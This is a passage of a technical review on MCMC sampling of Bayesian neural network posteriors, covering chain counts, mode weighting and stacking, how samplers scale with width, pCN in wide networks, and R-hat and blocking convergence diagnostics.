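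The minibatch version samples only approximately. It gets its randomness from batch noise, which distorts the stationary distribution if it is stronger in some directions than in others. Rescaling each weight by its estimated noise level reduces the distortion but does not remove it. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a known answer, the rescaling cut a standardised measure of squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, compared with 0.0001 for the full-batch sampler. The method also rejects steps with unusually large energy errors. This prevents the chain from diverging, but it is not a Metropolis–Hastings test and does not restore the exact posterior.

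Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, regard such step-size errors as minor compared with the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. They argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as training. In one of their comparisons, on the airfoil data, an ensemble needed 35 trained networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples and took longer to produce.

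Sampling is not always much better than a plain ensemble. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn from many artificial datasets and can then make predictions on a new dataset without further training. Deep ensembles improved the log-likelihood of these networks by about 2 to 3 percent. Chains started from the ensemble members could also help, but the plain ensemble gave most of the attainable gain for the same computation at prediction time.

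### How many chains it takes to find every mode

Wiese and colleagues derived their bound of 1,274 chains from the expected number needed to find every functional mode. If a new chain ends up in mode $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, finding all three of their assumed modes is like collecting a full set of three cards that turn up at random with unequal frequencies. The expected number of chains is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_k\frac{1}{\pi_k}-\sum_{j<k}\frac{1}{\pi_j+\pi_k}+1 .$$

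For probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, the expected number of chains, $\mathbb{E}[G]$, is about 13. By Markov's inequality, the chance of needing $\rho$ or more chains is at most $\mathbb{E}[G]/\rho$. This bound falls to 1 percent at about 1,300 chains, close to the 1,274 in the paper. That is far more than the expected 13 because Markov's inequality uses only the average.

Wiese and colleagues found some direct evidence that the number of modes is small, using a network with three tanh units. After they removed the symmetric copies from its samples, one functional mode remained for one artificial dataset and three remained for another. They attribute the three modes to the network's limited capacity, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

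Their comparison with deep ensembles is also hard to interpret. On the airfoil data, their ensemble of larger networks had a test log-likelihood of −2.17, while the ensemble in Sommer and colleagues' experiments reached 0.19. The architectures and training differed, but a gap of this size suggests the earlier baseline was weak.

### Modes in the wrong proportions

Even chains that find every mode can give the modes the wrong weights. Let $w_k$ be the posterior mass of mode $k$, and $B_k$ the average of an observable within it. If chains never cross between modes, pooling a large number of them gives the first of these sums, while the posterior average is the second:

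$$\sum_k \pi_k B_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k w_k B_k .$$

A posterior might have two modes with masses 0.9 and 0.1, where networks in the first predict 0 for some input and networks in the second predict 1. If training reaches both modes equally often, the pooled average is 0.5, but the posterior average is 0.1. The pooled samples also overstate the uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

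More computation does not correct this error. Longer chains sample each mode more thoroughly, and additional chains bring the pooled average closer to 0.5. Each chain could still pass the within-chain checks that Sommer and colleagues recommend. The error disappears only if chains cross between the modes often enough, if the modes give the same predictions, or if training happens to find each mode in proportion to its mass.

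Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) warn in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* that weighting chains equally is not justified in general and that the result can depend strongly on the starting points. In their example, 30 data points come from two clusters centred at 5 and −5, and the model fixes the first cluster's expected share of the data at two thirds. The posterior has a second mode in which the two centres are swapped. If 20 points belong to the larger cluster, the correct mode has about $2^{10}$, or roughly 1,000, times the mass of the swapped one. But four of their eight chains got stuck in the swapped mode, so equal weighting would give that mode half the total weight.

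Their remedy, called stacking, chooses a weight for each chain by how well the combination predicts the data. It maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}),$$

where $p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i})$ is the probability density that chain $k$ gives to observation $i$ when that observation is left out. An approximation by reweighting makes it unnecessary to rerun the chains for each observation.

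Stacking can predict better than the exact posterior. In another example from Yao and colleagues, half of the data lie around 10 and half around −10, but the model allows only one centre. With 100 observations, the posterior put almost all its mass on one side and so described only half of the data. Stacking gave that side a weight of 0.52 and predicted much better. However, the stacked weights do not estimate the posterior masses, and Yao and colleagues say the result can differ from Bayesian inference even with unlimited data.

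### When the proportions matter

The wrong proportions may be harmless or even helpful to someone who needs predictions. If the predictions of 0 and 1 in the two-mode example are probabilities of an event that occurs in 40 percent of such cases, the incorrect average of 0.5 has an expected log-likelihood of −0.69, while the correct average of 0.1 has −0.98. The incorrect average scores better whenever the event occurs more than about 27 percent of the time. A good score on held-out data is a sound reason to use the predictions, but it is little evidence about the posterior, as *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* also shows. It is a weaker reason to use them when the model will be applied to inputs that differ from the test data, because the modes may disagree more on those inputs.

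The proportions do matter when a theory predicts the posterior average. If the average test error is 0.100 in the mode with 90 percent of the mass and 0.120 in the other, the posterior average is 0.102. Weighting the modes equally gives 0.110, which is 8 percent too high. This error is as large as the biggest gaps Baglioni and colleagues found between their theory and their samples on artificial data, so a correct theory could appear to fail.

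Comparisons between priors have a similar problem. A new prior might change the masses of the two modes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. In the first example, the posterior prediction would move from 0.1 to 0.5, but the pooled prediction would stay at 0.5 if training still found both modes equally often. The change of prior would wrongly appear to have no effect.

Bayesian comparisons of priors or architectures often use the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior. Chains that start from trained networks do not provide it, because training goes straight to well-fitting weights and gives no estimate of how much of the prior they occupy. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, estimates the marginal likelihood with a population of networks drawn from the prior and uses the method to compare Bayesian neural network architectures. The algorithm lowers a ceiling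 on the loss in stages and estimates how much of the prior remains below each new level. If every stage keeps half of the remaining prior, the networks left after 100 stages represent about $10^{-30}$ of the original.

Samples used as a reference standard also need to come from each mode in the right proportion. Suppose someone compares a deep ensemble with chains started from its own members. In the two-mode example, both would predict 0.5, and the ensemble would appear to match the posterior, although the correct prediction is 0.1.

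## Whether a larger network is harder to sample

The number of weights is only one of the obstacles to sampling. Papamarkou and colleagues' chains often disagreed on networks with fewer than 30 weights, while Baglioni and colleagues obtained consistent averages from far larger networks. Adding weights can still slow a chain down, and with most standard samplers it does so even on very simple targets.

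### Steps that shrink with dimension

An accept/reject test adds up the errors from all the weights. Suppose that the target density is a product of $d$ identical smooth factors, one for each weight, and that the chain is already in equilibrium. The logarithm of the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is then roughly Gaussian. If its variance is $s^2$, detailed balance fixes its mean at $-s^2/2$, and the average acceptance probability is

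$$a = 2\,\Phi(-s/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. At a fixed step size $s$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so acceptance falls towards zero unless the steps shrink.

How fast they must shrink depends on the accuracy of the proposal. Random-walk Metropolis adds noise of standard deviation $\delta$ to each weight and makes an error proportional to $\delta$ per weight. MALA's gradient cancels the largest terms and leaves an error proportional to $\delta^3$. For HMC with a fixed trajectory length, the error is proportional to the square of the leapfrog step. Keeping the total error constant gives these standard results:

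| Sampler | Size of one step | Steps per independent sample | Increase in steps for 100 times as many weights | Most efficient acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | $d^{-1/2}$ | $d$ | 100 | 23% |
| MALA | $d^{-1/6}$ | $d^{1/3}$ | 4.6 | 57% |
| HMC | $d^{-1/4}$ | $d^{1/4}$ | 3.2 | 65% |

The first two samplers move by random walk, so they need about $1/\delta^2$ steps to cover a fixed distance, while HMC needs only about the inverse of its step size. In MALA's update formula, $\eta$ is proportional to $\delta^2$, so it shrinks as $d^{-1/3}$.

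Network posteriors violate all of these assumptions. The weights are dependent, the posterior's curvature differs across them, ReLU activations put kinks in the posterior density, and chains do not start in equilibrium. Even for strongly log-concave targets, the general bound for MALA grows as $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d^{1/3}$.

In Baglioni and colleagues' runs, MALA's acceptance rate fell from 80 to 40 percent between five and ten hidden layers. The number of weights between hidden layers rises from 160,000 to 360,000, which multiplies $s$ by 1.5 and, according to the formula, should lower acceptance only to about 70 percent. The formula doesn't explain the rest of the drop, which suggests that the deeper posterior is harder for MALA to follow.

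LMC has no accept/reject test, so its steps need not shrink to keep acceptance up.

### A proposal that preserves the prior

In a standard Gaussian with 160,000 dimensions, a typical state has a squared length of 160,000, give or take about 570. A random-walk proposal with $\delta = 0.2$ adds noise that raises this to about 166,400, far outside the typical range, and the average acceptance probability is about $10^{-349}$. pCN avoids this growth by shrinking the old weights before adding noise, and it would accept every proposal on this target.

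Data make acceptance depend on dimension again. Suppose the data raise the variance from 1 to 1.5 in each of $N$ independent directions. With $\phi = 0.2$, the formula above gives an acceptance rate of 56 percent for $N = 200$, 7 percent for $N = 2{,}000$ and less than one in 100 million for $N = 20{,}000$. To keep acceptance constant, $\phi$ would have to shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as in random-walk Metropolis. Adding directions that the data don't affect doesn't lower pCN's acceptance rate, but adding directions that the data change does lower it at a fixed $\phi$.

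### A change of variables for wide networks

Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, found a way to bring the posterior close to the prior. They leave the hidden-layer weights $W$ as they are and transform only the output weights $v$. With all weights scaled to have prior variance 1, the new output weights are

$$u = \Sigma^{-1/2}(v-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = \Big(I + \tfrac{1}{T}\Psi^{\top}\Psi\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{T}\,\Sigma\,\Psi^{\top}y .$$

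Here $y$ contains the training labels, and the $P\times N$ matrix $\Psi$ contains the last hidden layer's activations on the training inputs, with the factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the prior's scale included.

Once the hidden weights are fixed, the training outputs $\Psi v$ are linear in $v$, so Bayesian linear regression gives a Gaussian posterior for $v$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Subtracting $\mu$ from $v$ and whitening with $\Sigma$ gives $u$, which is exactly standard Gaussian at any width and for any hidden weights.

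The hidden weights themselves have the posterior

$$p(W\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p_0(W)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det \hat K}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\, y^{\top}\hat K^{-1}y\Big), \qquad \hat K = T\,I + \Psi\Psi^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $\Psi\Psi^{\top}$ is an average over the $N$ hidden units of a product of two activations. In a wide network these averages hardly depend on which weights are drawn from the prior, and $\hat K$ approaches a fixed matrix. The factor multiplying $p_0(W)$ is then nearly the same for almost every $W$, so the posterior of the hidden weights approaches their prior. The transformation of the output weights then contains nearly all the information in the data.

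In *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, Hron and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the transformed posterior and the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, approaches zero as the layers widen. Their sampler mixes faster in wider networks, and they report an effective sample size up to 50 times higher than without the transformation.

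The exact formula for $u$ requires squared loss and a linear output layer. The sampler must also factorise a $P\times P$ or $N\times N$ matrix, whichever is smaller, each time the hidden weights change. This is easy for 256 examples, but for 10,000 examples and an equally wide network it takes about 60,000 times as much arithmetic.

### Measurements from width 512 to 8,192

Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, combine this transformation with pCN. They prove that the acceptance probability tends to 1 as the narrowest layer widens, for any fixed step size $\phi$ below 1. The proof follows from the formula for the hidden weights. pCN's acceptance ratio compares the data factor at the old and new weights, and both values approach the same constant. (The paper prints this factor with the determinant inverted and the sign of the exponent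 reversed, but the limit is the same.)

The same result holds for pCNL, a version of pCN that also uses gradients, and for a method that samples only the hidden weights with pCN and then draws the output weights directly from their Gaussian distribution.

They tested the samplers on 256 CIFAR-10 images at $T = 0.01$, using networks with one hidden layer of 512 to 8,192 units. For each setting, one chain ran for a million steps, of which they discarded the first 20,000 and then kept every 25th. For R-hat they ran three chains at widths from 512 to about 4,000. All the samplers used the transformed weights, including a Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampler for comparison. The table gives the trends as width increased, with $\phi = 0.1$:

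| Sampler | Acceptance rate | Effective sample size per step | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| pCN | Rose | Rose | Moved closer to 1 |
| pCNL | Rose | Rose | Close to 1 at every width |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin | Fell | Fell | Rose and became more variable |

The widest network had about 25 million weights, 16 times as many as the narrowest, yet pCN sampled it more efficiently, which is clear evidence that adding weights does not always slow a chain. The Langevin sampler got worse with width on the same posteriors, so the effect of width also depends on the algorithm. pCN did much worse than pCNL in the narrower networks, but its acceptance rate caught up with pCNL's as the width grew and sometimes exceeded it.

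High acceptance is useful only if the steps are large. If pCN accepts every proposal, the correlation with an earlier set of weights falls by a factor of $e$ in about $2/\phi^2$ steps, which is 50 steps at $\phi = 0.2$ and 20,000 at $\phi = 0.01$. The 980,000 steps after burn-in would then give about 10,000 effective samples of a weight at $\phi = 0.2$ but about 25 at $\phi = 0.01$. Pezzetti and colleagues did find a very low effective sample size at $\phi = 0.01$ for both pCN and pCNL.

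They used a lenient R-hat threshold of 1.2 to judge convergence, and they have no theorem on how quickly the chain converges. They suggest combining their result with earlier work in which a positive lower bound on pCN's acceptance rate helps guarantee convergence at a speed that does not depend on dimension.

### Data that grow with the width

These theorems assume a fixed dataset as the width grows, so the load $\alpha = P/N$ tends to zero. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) make the same assumption in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, where they prove that the network's posterior over functions converges to that of a Gaussian process. In Pezzetti and colleagues' experiments, the load fell from 0.5 to 0.03 as the width rose, so the measurements combine the effect of more weights with the effect of fewer examples per unit of width.

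The argument no longer works if the number of data points grows in proportion to the width. Each entry of $\hat K$ still converges, but the matrix also gains rows, and small changes across all of them can add up to a large change in the data factor.

The approximate theory of Baglioni and colleagues indicates how large this effect is. In their fully connected networks with a single output, finite width multiplies the infinite-width kernel by a number $Q$. Under the prior, $Q$ is close to 1 in a wide network, and with one hidden layer the probability of another value is roughly

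$$\exp\!\Big[-\frac{N}{2}\,(Q-1-\ln Q)\Big].$$

At a fixed load, the posterior generally favours a value of $Q$ that stays away from 1 as the network grows. If that value is 1.5, the formula gives a prior probability of about 1 in 13,000 at a width of 200 and about $10^{-41}$ at a width of 2,000. Typical posterior weights therefore become rarer under the prior as the network grows at a fixed load, but more typical of the prior if the amount of data is fixed instead.

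This resembles the earlier Gaussian example, where the data changed the variance in $N$ directions. By that analogy, pCN's steps would again have to shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$ even after the change of variables. A network ten times as wide would then need about ten times as many steps, which is a serious slowdown but far from exponential. The analogy leaves out any barriers between regions, so it doesn't guarantee that the chain converges.

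### Guarantees from log-concave coupling

Some provable results do allow the data to grow with the width. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output weights are fixed at $\pm V/N$, where $V$ is a constant. Only the $N d$ weights from the $d$ inputs to the $N$ hidden units are random. The prior is uniform over weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 for each hidden unit. Inputs must lie between −1 and 1, and the activation function must have two bounded derivatives, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

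The posterior over these weights can have many modes. To deal with them, McDonald and Barron introduce an extra random number for every combination of a training example $\mu$ and a hidden unit $i$:

$$\xi_{\mu i} = w_i\cdot x_\mu + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } 1/\rho .$$

Conditioning on these numbers adds the term $-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_{\mu,i}(\xi_{\mu i}-w_i\cdot x_\mu)^2$ to the log density of the weights. If $\rho$ is large enough, this term outweighs the upward curvature that the activation function can cause, and the distribution of the weights given $\xi$ is log-concave. If the distribution of $\xi$ is log-concave as well, a sampler can draw $\xi$ first and then the weights, and neither step has to cross between modes. To prove that the distribution of $\xi$ is log-concave, McDonald and Barron also restrict $\xi$ to a bounded region that contains nearly all of its probability.

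The theorem requires

$$N d \;\ge\; C\,(P/T)^2,$$

with $C$ depending on $V$, the labels and the activation function. Another condition requires $N$ times a logarithmic factor to be at most $P/T$, so the width cannot run far ahead of the data. At a fixed load and temperature, the number of inputs has to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

The number of inputs required is impractically large. For $V = 1$ and labels of $\pm1$, $C$ is at least about 480. With 200 hidden units, 500 examples and $T = 0.01$, each example would need about six billion inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. McDonald and Barron point out that repeating the existing inputs can produce any number of them. The network can still represent the same functions, but the prior changes. With $k$ copies of an input, the prior standard deviation of its total weight falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The guarantee then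 comes partly from a prior that keeps the network much closer to zero.

McDonald and Barron's *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024) gives a related result for Gaussian priors. The result holds for any number of inputs, but only if the prior variance is small enough.

They have no guarantee that the posterior predicts well under the conditions that make it easy to sample. With a prior on a discrete grid of weights, they could prove either good prediction or fast sampling, but not both, because the two proofs needed incompatible grid spacings. They leave the choice of sampler and its step size to later work. They conjecture that $Nd > C\,P/T$ may be enough, with a different constant. In the example above, that would reduce the required number of inputs by a factor of about 50,000, ignoring the change in the constant.

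### Larger networks that did sample worse

Sommer and colleagues found a link between overparametrization and sampling difficulty in much smaller networks. Few of their randomly started chains beat linear regression in networks with three hidden layers, but most did in the smallest networks. The table gives the shares for two of their datasets:

| Hidden layers | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One of 2 units | 100%, 88% | 89%, 65% |
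| One of 8 units | 100%, 100% | 69%, 88% |
| Two of 16 units | 92%, 97% | 0%, 6% |
| One of 64 units | 56%, 53% | 8%, 17% |
| Three of 32 units | 31%, 39% | 0%, 0% |

The trend is strong, but more weights may not be its direct cause. Sommer and colleagues note that chains did badly when the prior variance did not depend on the size of each layer. With a variance of 1 for every weight and no factor $1/\sqrt{N}$, each ReLU layer of 32 units multiplies the typical squared size of the signal by 16, so three such layers multiply it by about 4,000. A larger network then starts much further from sensible outputs. This does not happen in the networks of Hron and colleagues or Baglioni and colleagues, because their scaling keeps the prior outputs at a similar size.

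Tuning also affected the results. HMC with fixed settings beat linear regression in only 1 percent of all experiments, while NUTS did much better. Sommer and colleagues doubted that the number of separate modes simply increases with network size, because the chains moved more freely in the middle layers.

In *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, Carter and Sell (2025) also report better mixing with fewer random weights. In their prior, the variance of the weight between units $j$ and $i$ of successive hidden layers is proportional to $1/(ij)^{\kappa}$, with $\kappa > 1$, so higher-numbered units matter less. For $\kappa = 2$, the sum of the variances of all the weights between two layers is at most 2.7 times the largest variance, however wide the layers are. The unequal variances also break the symmetry between hidden units, which reduces the number of modes.

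They then fixed most of the weights at values found by training and sampled only the rest. In a network with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units and about 2,700 parameters, they sampled 13 or 46. These chains mixed faster than chains over the full network, but they targeted a different, simpler posterior. The comparison therefore supports sampling fewer weights when an approximate measure of uncertainty is enough, but it does not isolate the effect of dimension on a given posterior.

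### Networks of width 10,000

Baglioni and colleagues find that sampling slows as both network size and load increase, but they judge that it would still be feasible for widths and training sets of about 10,000 or more at a load near 1. They are extrapolating from experiments with widths mostly in the hundreds and at most 1,000 training examples.

A rough count of operations suggests that the estimate is plausible but the computation demanding. Five hidden layers of 10,000 units are connected by 400 million weights. One gradient over 10,000 examples takes about $2.4\times10^{13}$ operations, 50,000 times as many as a gradient over 500 examples for the network of width 200. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, an LMC chain of 10 million steps would take four weeks. If the autocorrelation time also grew in proportion to the width, reaching the same statistical precision would take 50 times as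 many steps.

A low load does not guarantee that such a run will succeed. Baglioni and colleagues show a poorly converged example with four hidden layers of 2,500 ReLU units and 1,000 examples, a load of only 0.4. After eight million LMC steps, two chains still gave clearly different average test errors, and R-hat for the outputs was about 1.4. This network used a scaling that divides the output by $\sqrt{N} = 50$ and the temperature by 2,500. This is equivalent to keeping the usual output and a temperature of 0.1 but making the labels 50 times larger, so the data pull the posterior much further from the prior than in the standard set-up. The network's size added to the problem by limiting the chains to eight million steps in the 20 hours available.

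## What convergence diagnostics can and cannot show

In the width-2,500 run, the two chains gave clearly different test errors, which is reason to distrust both averages. Most failures are harder to spot, but convergence diagnostics, which are calculated from the chains' own samples, may reveal them. Baglioni and colleagues used three: plots of each run's history, the blocking method and R-hat.

### Trace plots

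A trace plot shows an observable, such as the test error, against the step number, with one line for each chain. After equilibration, the lines should fluctuate around the same constant level with the same spread. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, point out two ways this can fail. Each chain may look stable while the chains sit at different levels, and plotting only one chain will not reveal this. The chains may also cover the same range overall while each is still drifting, which is not visible if only their overall averages are compared.

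Many trace plots include a running mean, which can look settled too early. If the test error shifts by 10 percent for the last million steps of a ten-million-step run, the running mean moves by only 1 percent.

Vehtari and colleagues prefer rank plots. They rank the samples from all the chains together, from smallest to largest, and plot a histogram of the ranks for each chain. If four chains follow the same distribution, each supplies about a quarter of the samples in every range of ranks, and the histograms are roughly flat. A chain that never reaches the largest values has a gap at the high end of its histogram, which is easier to see than a difference between the overlapping lines of a trace plot.

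Nobody can inspect such plots for 1,000 test images and several dozen networks, so researchers also need numerical summaries.

### The blocking method

The blocking method estimates the statistical error of a chain's average:

1. Cut the run of $n$ samples into blocks of $b$ successive samples, and average the observable within each block.
2. Treat the block averages as independent, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of blocks.
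3. Repeat with longer blocks until the estimate stops growing.

With short blocks, the averages of neighbouring blocks are still correlated and the estimated error is too small. Once the blocks are much longer than the autocorrelation time, the averages are nearly independent and the estimate levels off.

The earlier example had 10,000 stored networks, with correlations in the test error that shrink by a factor $e$ every 50 samples. The true error of the average is $0.1\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the test error. The blocking method would on average give these estimates:

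| Block length | Number of blocks | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $0.010\sigma$ |
| 50 | 200 | $0.061\sigma$ |
| 500 | 20 | $0.095\sigma$ |
| 2,000 | 5 | $0.099\sigma$ |

The longest blocks give the least biased estimate, but a standard deviation calculated from five values is uncertain by about 35 percent, compared with about 16 percent for 20 values. This run is 200 autocorrelation times long, and a much shorter one would have too few long blocks to show a recognisable plateau.

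The height $\delta$ of the plateau also gives the autocorrelation time, $\tau = n\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Here that is $10{,}000 \times 0.01/2 = 50$ samples.

One can instead estimate the correlation $\rho_k$ at each lag $k$ and add them up, but the sum needs a cut-off. With the usual estimator, the correlations from lag 1 to the end of the run always add up to $-1/2$, which would make the autocorrelation time zero for any data. Vehtari and colleagues use Charles Geyer's rule, adding the correlations in pairs of neighbouring lags and stopping when a pair's sum is no longer positive.

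Both methods can miss slow changes. Suppose that 90 percent of the test error's variance comes from fluctuations with an autocorrelation time of 50 samples, and the other 10 percent from a component that takes 100,000 samples to change. During a run of 10,000 samples, the slow component hardly moves, so it acts like a constant offset. The blocking estimate of the standard error levels off near $0.095\sigma$, while the true value is about $0.33\sigma$. A second chain with an independent start would probably have a different offset, so comparing the two chains can reveal the slow component.

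### R-hat by hand

R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For $m$ chains of $n$ samples each, let $\bar B_j$ be the average of the observable in chain $j$, $s_j^2$ its variance in that chain, and $\bar B$ the average over all the chains. Then

$$V = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\bar B_j-\bar B)^2,\qquad W=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W+V}{W}} .$$

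Take two long chains whose average test errors are 0.9 and 1.1, each with a variance of 0.01. The overall average is 1.0, so $V = 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. Since $W = 0.01$ and $(n-1)/n$ is close to 1,

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.01+0.02}{0.01}} = \sqrt 3 \approx 1.73,$$

which is far above any accepted limit.

Now suppose the posterior average is 0.9 but both chains are stuck in a region where the average is 1.1. Then $V$ is close to 0 and R-hat is 1, the value for perfect agreement.

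Drifting chains can also give an R-hat of 1. If one chain's observable rises steadily from 0 to 1 while another's falls from 1 to 0, both chains average 0.5. The standard remedy is to split every chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. The four halves average 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, so the variance between their averages is $V = 1/12$. The variance within each half is $1/48$, and R-hat becomes $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$.

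The effective sample size should account for differences between chains. Vehtari and colleagues combine the chains' correlations so that disagreement between chains counts as correlation that does not decay with lag. For the chains with averages of 0.9 and 1.1, the combined correlation is $1 - 1/\hat R^2 = 2/3$ at every lag, even if successive samples within each chain are independent. When chains are stuck in separate modes, the effective sample size is close to the number of modes found. Estimating it for each chain separately leaves out the disagreement between chains, as happened with Papamarkou and colleagues' HMC chains on exclusive-or.

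### Differences that the original R-hat misses

The original R-hat compares only the chains' averages, so it is close to 1 when chains have the same average but different spreads. It can also fail when an observable has infinite variance, because a few huge values hide any difference between the chains.

Vehtari and colleagues demonstrated both failures with four artificial chains of 1,000 samples, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In one experiment, they gave one chain a third of the variance of the others. In the other, they drew all the chains from a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and shifted one by two units. The older R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in every repetition. Their new version detected both problems.

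The new version of R-hat adds *rank-normalization* and *folding*. Rank-normalization replaces each sample with its rank among the pooled samples, then replaces that rank with the value expected at that rank under a standard Gaussian. The largest of 4,000 samples becomes about 3.6, however extreme it was. Folding replaces each sample with its distance from the overall median before ranking, which turns a difference in spread between chains into a difference in averages. The reported R-hat is the larger of the values with and without folding.

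For example, two Gaussian chains with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 have an ordinary R-hat of 1. Their average distances from the median are 0.80 and 2.39, and R-hat computed on these distances is about 1.30, even without rank-normalization.

The test error of sampled networks includes the output's variance, so two chains can agree on the mean output for every image and still give different test errors if their outputs differ in spread. Baglioni and colleagues used the original R-hat for the outputs, which can miss such differences, but they also compared the standard deviation of the output on individual images, which makes up for much of this limitation.

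Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compare how often each chain falls below a given cut-off. In the Gaussian example, 97.7 percent of one chain and 74.8 percent of the other lie below 2, which gives an R-hat of about 1.12 at that cut-off. Their overall indicator is the largest R-hat over all cut-offs, and it detects some failures that other versions of R-hat miss. They still write that diagnosing convergence "remains an essentially unsolved problem".

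### Why the limit fell from 1.1 to 1.01

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992 and interpreted it as the factor by which the estimated spread of the posterior might still shrink if the chains ran longer. Under that interpretation, a value of 1.1 meant that longer runs would add little precision.

This interpretation assumes that the chains start far apart and steadily come together. But early in a run, all the chains can move towards the centre of the distribution before spreading out again. Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can then fall below 1.1 well before convergence, but that it falls below 1.01 too early much less often. This can happen with neural networks if the chains start with very small weights, because the networks' outputs are then all close to zero.

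The older limit of 1.1 also allows large differences between chains. With two chains, R-hat reaches 1.1 only when their averages are about 0.65 standard deviations apart, and 1.01 when they are 0.2 apart. In the example with a slow component, several chains with independent starts would typically give an R-hat of about 1.06, which would pass the old limit but fail the new one.

Chains that follow exactly the same distribution still differ by chance. If each has $e$ effective samples, R-hat is typically about

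$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1+\frac1e}.$$

R-hat is about 1.01 when each chain has 50 effective samples, while about five are enough for 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains, splitting each in half, and relying on R-hat only if the half-chains average at least 50 effective samples each. For four chains, that is a total of at least 400.

### A good run and a poor run

Baglioni and colleagues published the full diagnostics for a well-behaved pair of LMC chains and a poorly converged pair. Both pairs used ReLU networks and photographs of cars and planes.

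| | Good run | Poor run |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 | 4 |
| Width | 200 | 2,500 |
| Training examples | 500 | 1,000 |
| Temperature | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Steps per chain | About 10 million | 8 million |
| Blocking estimate | Same plateau in both chains | No plateau |
| Average R-hat of the outputs | Close to 1 | About 1.4 |

In the good run, both chains reached a plateau of the same height, within statistical noise, at blocks of about 500,000 steps. Comparing plateau heights is a useful extra check because the autocorrelation time depends on the sampler and the posterior but not on the starting weights. If the heights clearly differ, at least one chain has not explored the posterior properly.

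The agreement is real but not very precise. Each chain has only 20 blocks of this length, so its plateau is uncertain by about 16 percent. If the plateau began at about ten autocorrelation times, as in the blocking example above, each chain would hold about 100 effective samples of the test error. Two such chains would hold about 200, short of Vehtari and colleagues' total of 400.

In the poor run, the estimated error kept growing up to the longest blocks and the two chains gave different curves, so the error bars at the longest blocks were still too small. The trace plots showed both sudden instabilities and slow fluctuations. An R-hat of 1.4 means that the two chains' averages for a typical output were about 1.4 standard deviations apart.

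The poor run's sampling problem could not have been predicted from its length. The relaxation time of an unconstrained direction, $1/(\eta T\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/2$, is 200,000 steps in both runs, so the poor run lasted 40 relaxation times and the good run 50. The slow motion must have come from elsewhere in the posterior. The runs differ in too many settings to tell which setting caused it, but they show that blocking and R-hat can distinguish a bad run from a good one on networks of this size.

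### One value for each test image

Baglioni and colleagues report R-hat values averaged over the test images, which can hide a small group of images with high R-hat. If R-hat is 1.00 for 950 images and 1.80 for the other 50, the average is 1.04.

Something like this happened in the poor run, where the sampled outputs roughly agreed with the theory for most images but differed more for a smaller subset. Baglioni and colleagues saw the same pattern in other runs with this scaling that were closer to convergence, where an average R-hat would be more likely to look acceptable. It is better to report the whole distribution of R-hat, or at least the share of images above 1.01 and the largest values. Izmailov and colleagues partly did this by giving the share of probabilities with an R-hat below 1.1.

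With 1,000 images, R-hat will exceed the limit for some of them by chance. Running the chains for longer helps to separate chance from real disagreement. By the formula above, doubling the length roughly halves the excess over 1 that comes from chance, so an R-hat of 1.02 would fall to about 1.01. If the chains are stuck in regions with different outputs, R-hat stays about the same.

### Observables that could reveal slow motion

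Diagnostics apply only to the observables they are calculated for. Individual weights are a poor choice, since they differ between symmetric copies of the same network. The sum of the squared weights in each layer is better, since it does not change when hidden units swap places or change sign. It could also reveal an early layer that moves much more slowly than the rest. Another option is the similarity between the hidden-layer activations for two inputs, which Baglioni and colleagues calculated for a different purpose. The network's outputs on inputs far from the training data are also useful, because the data constrain them less.

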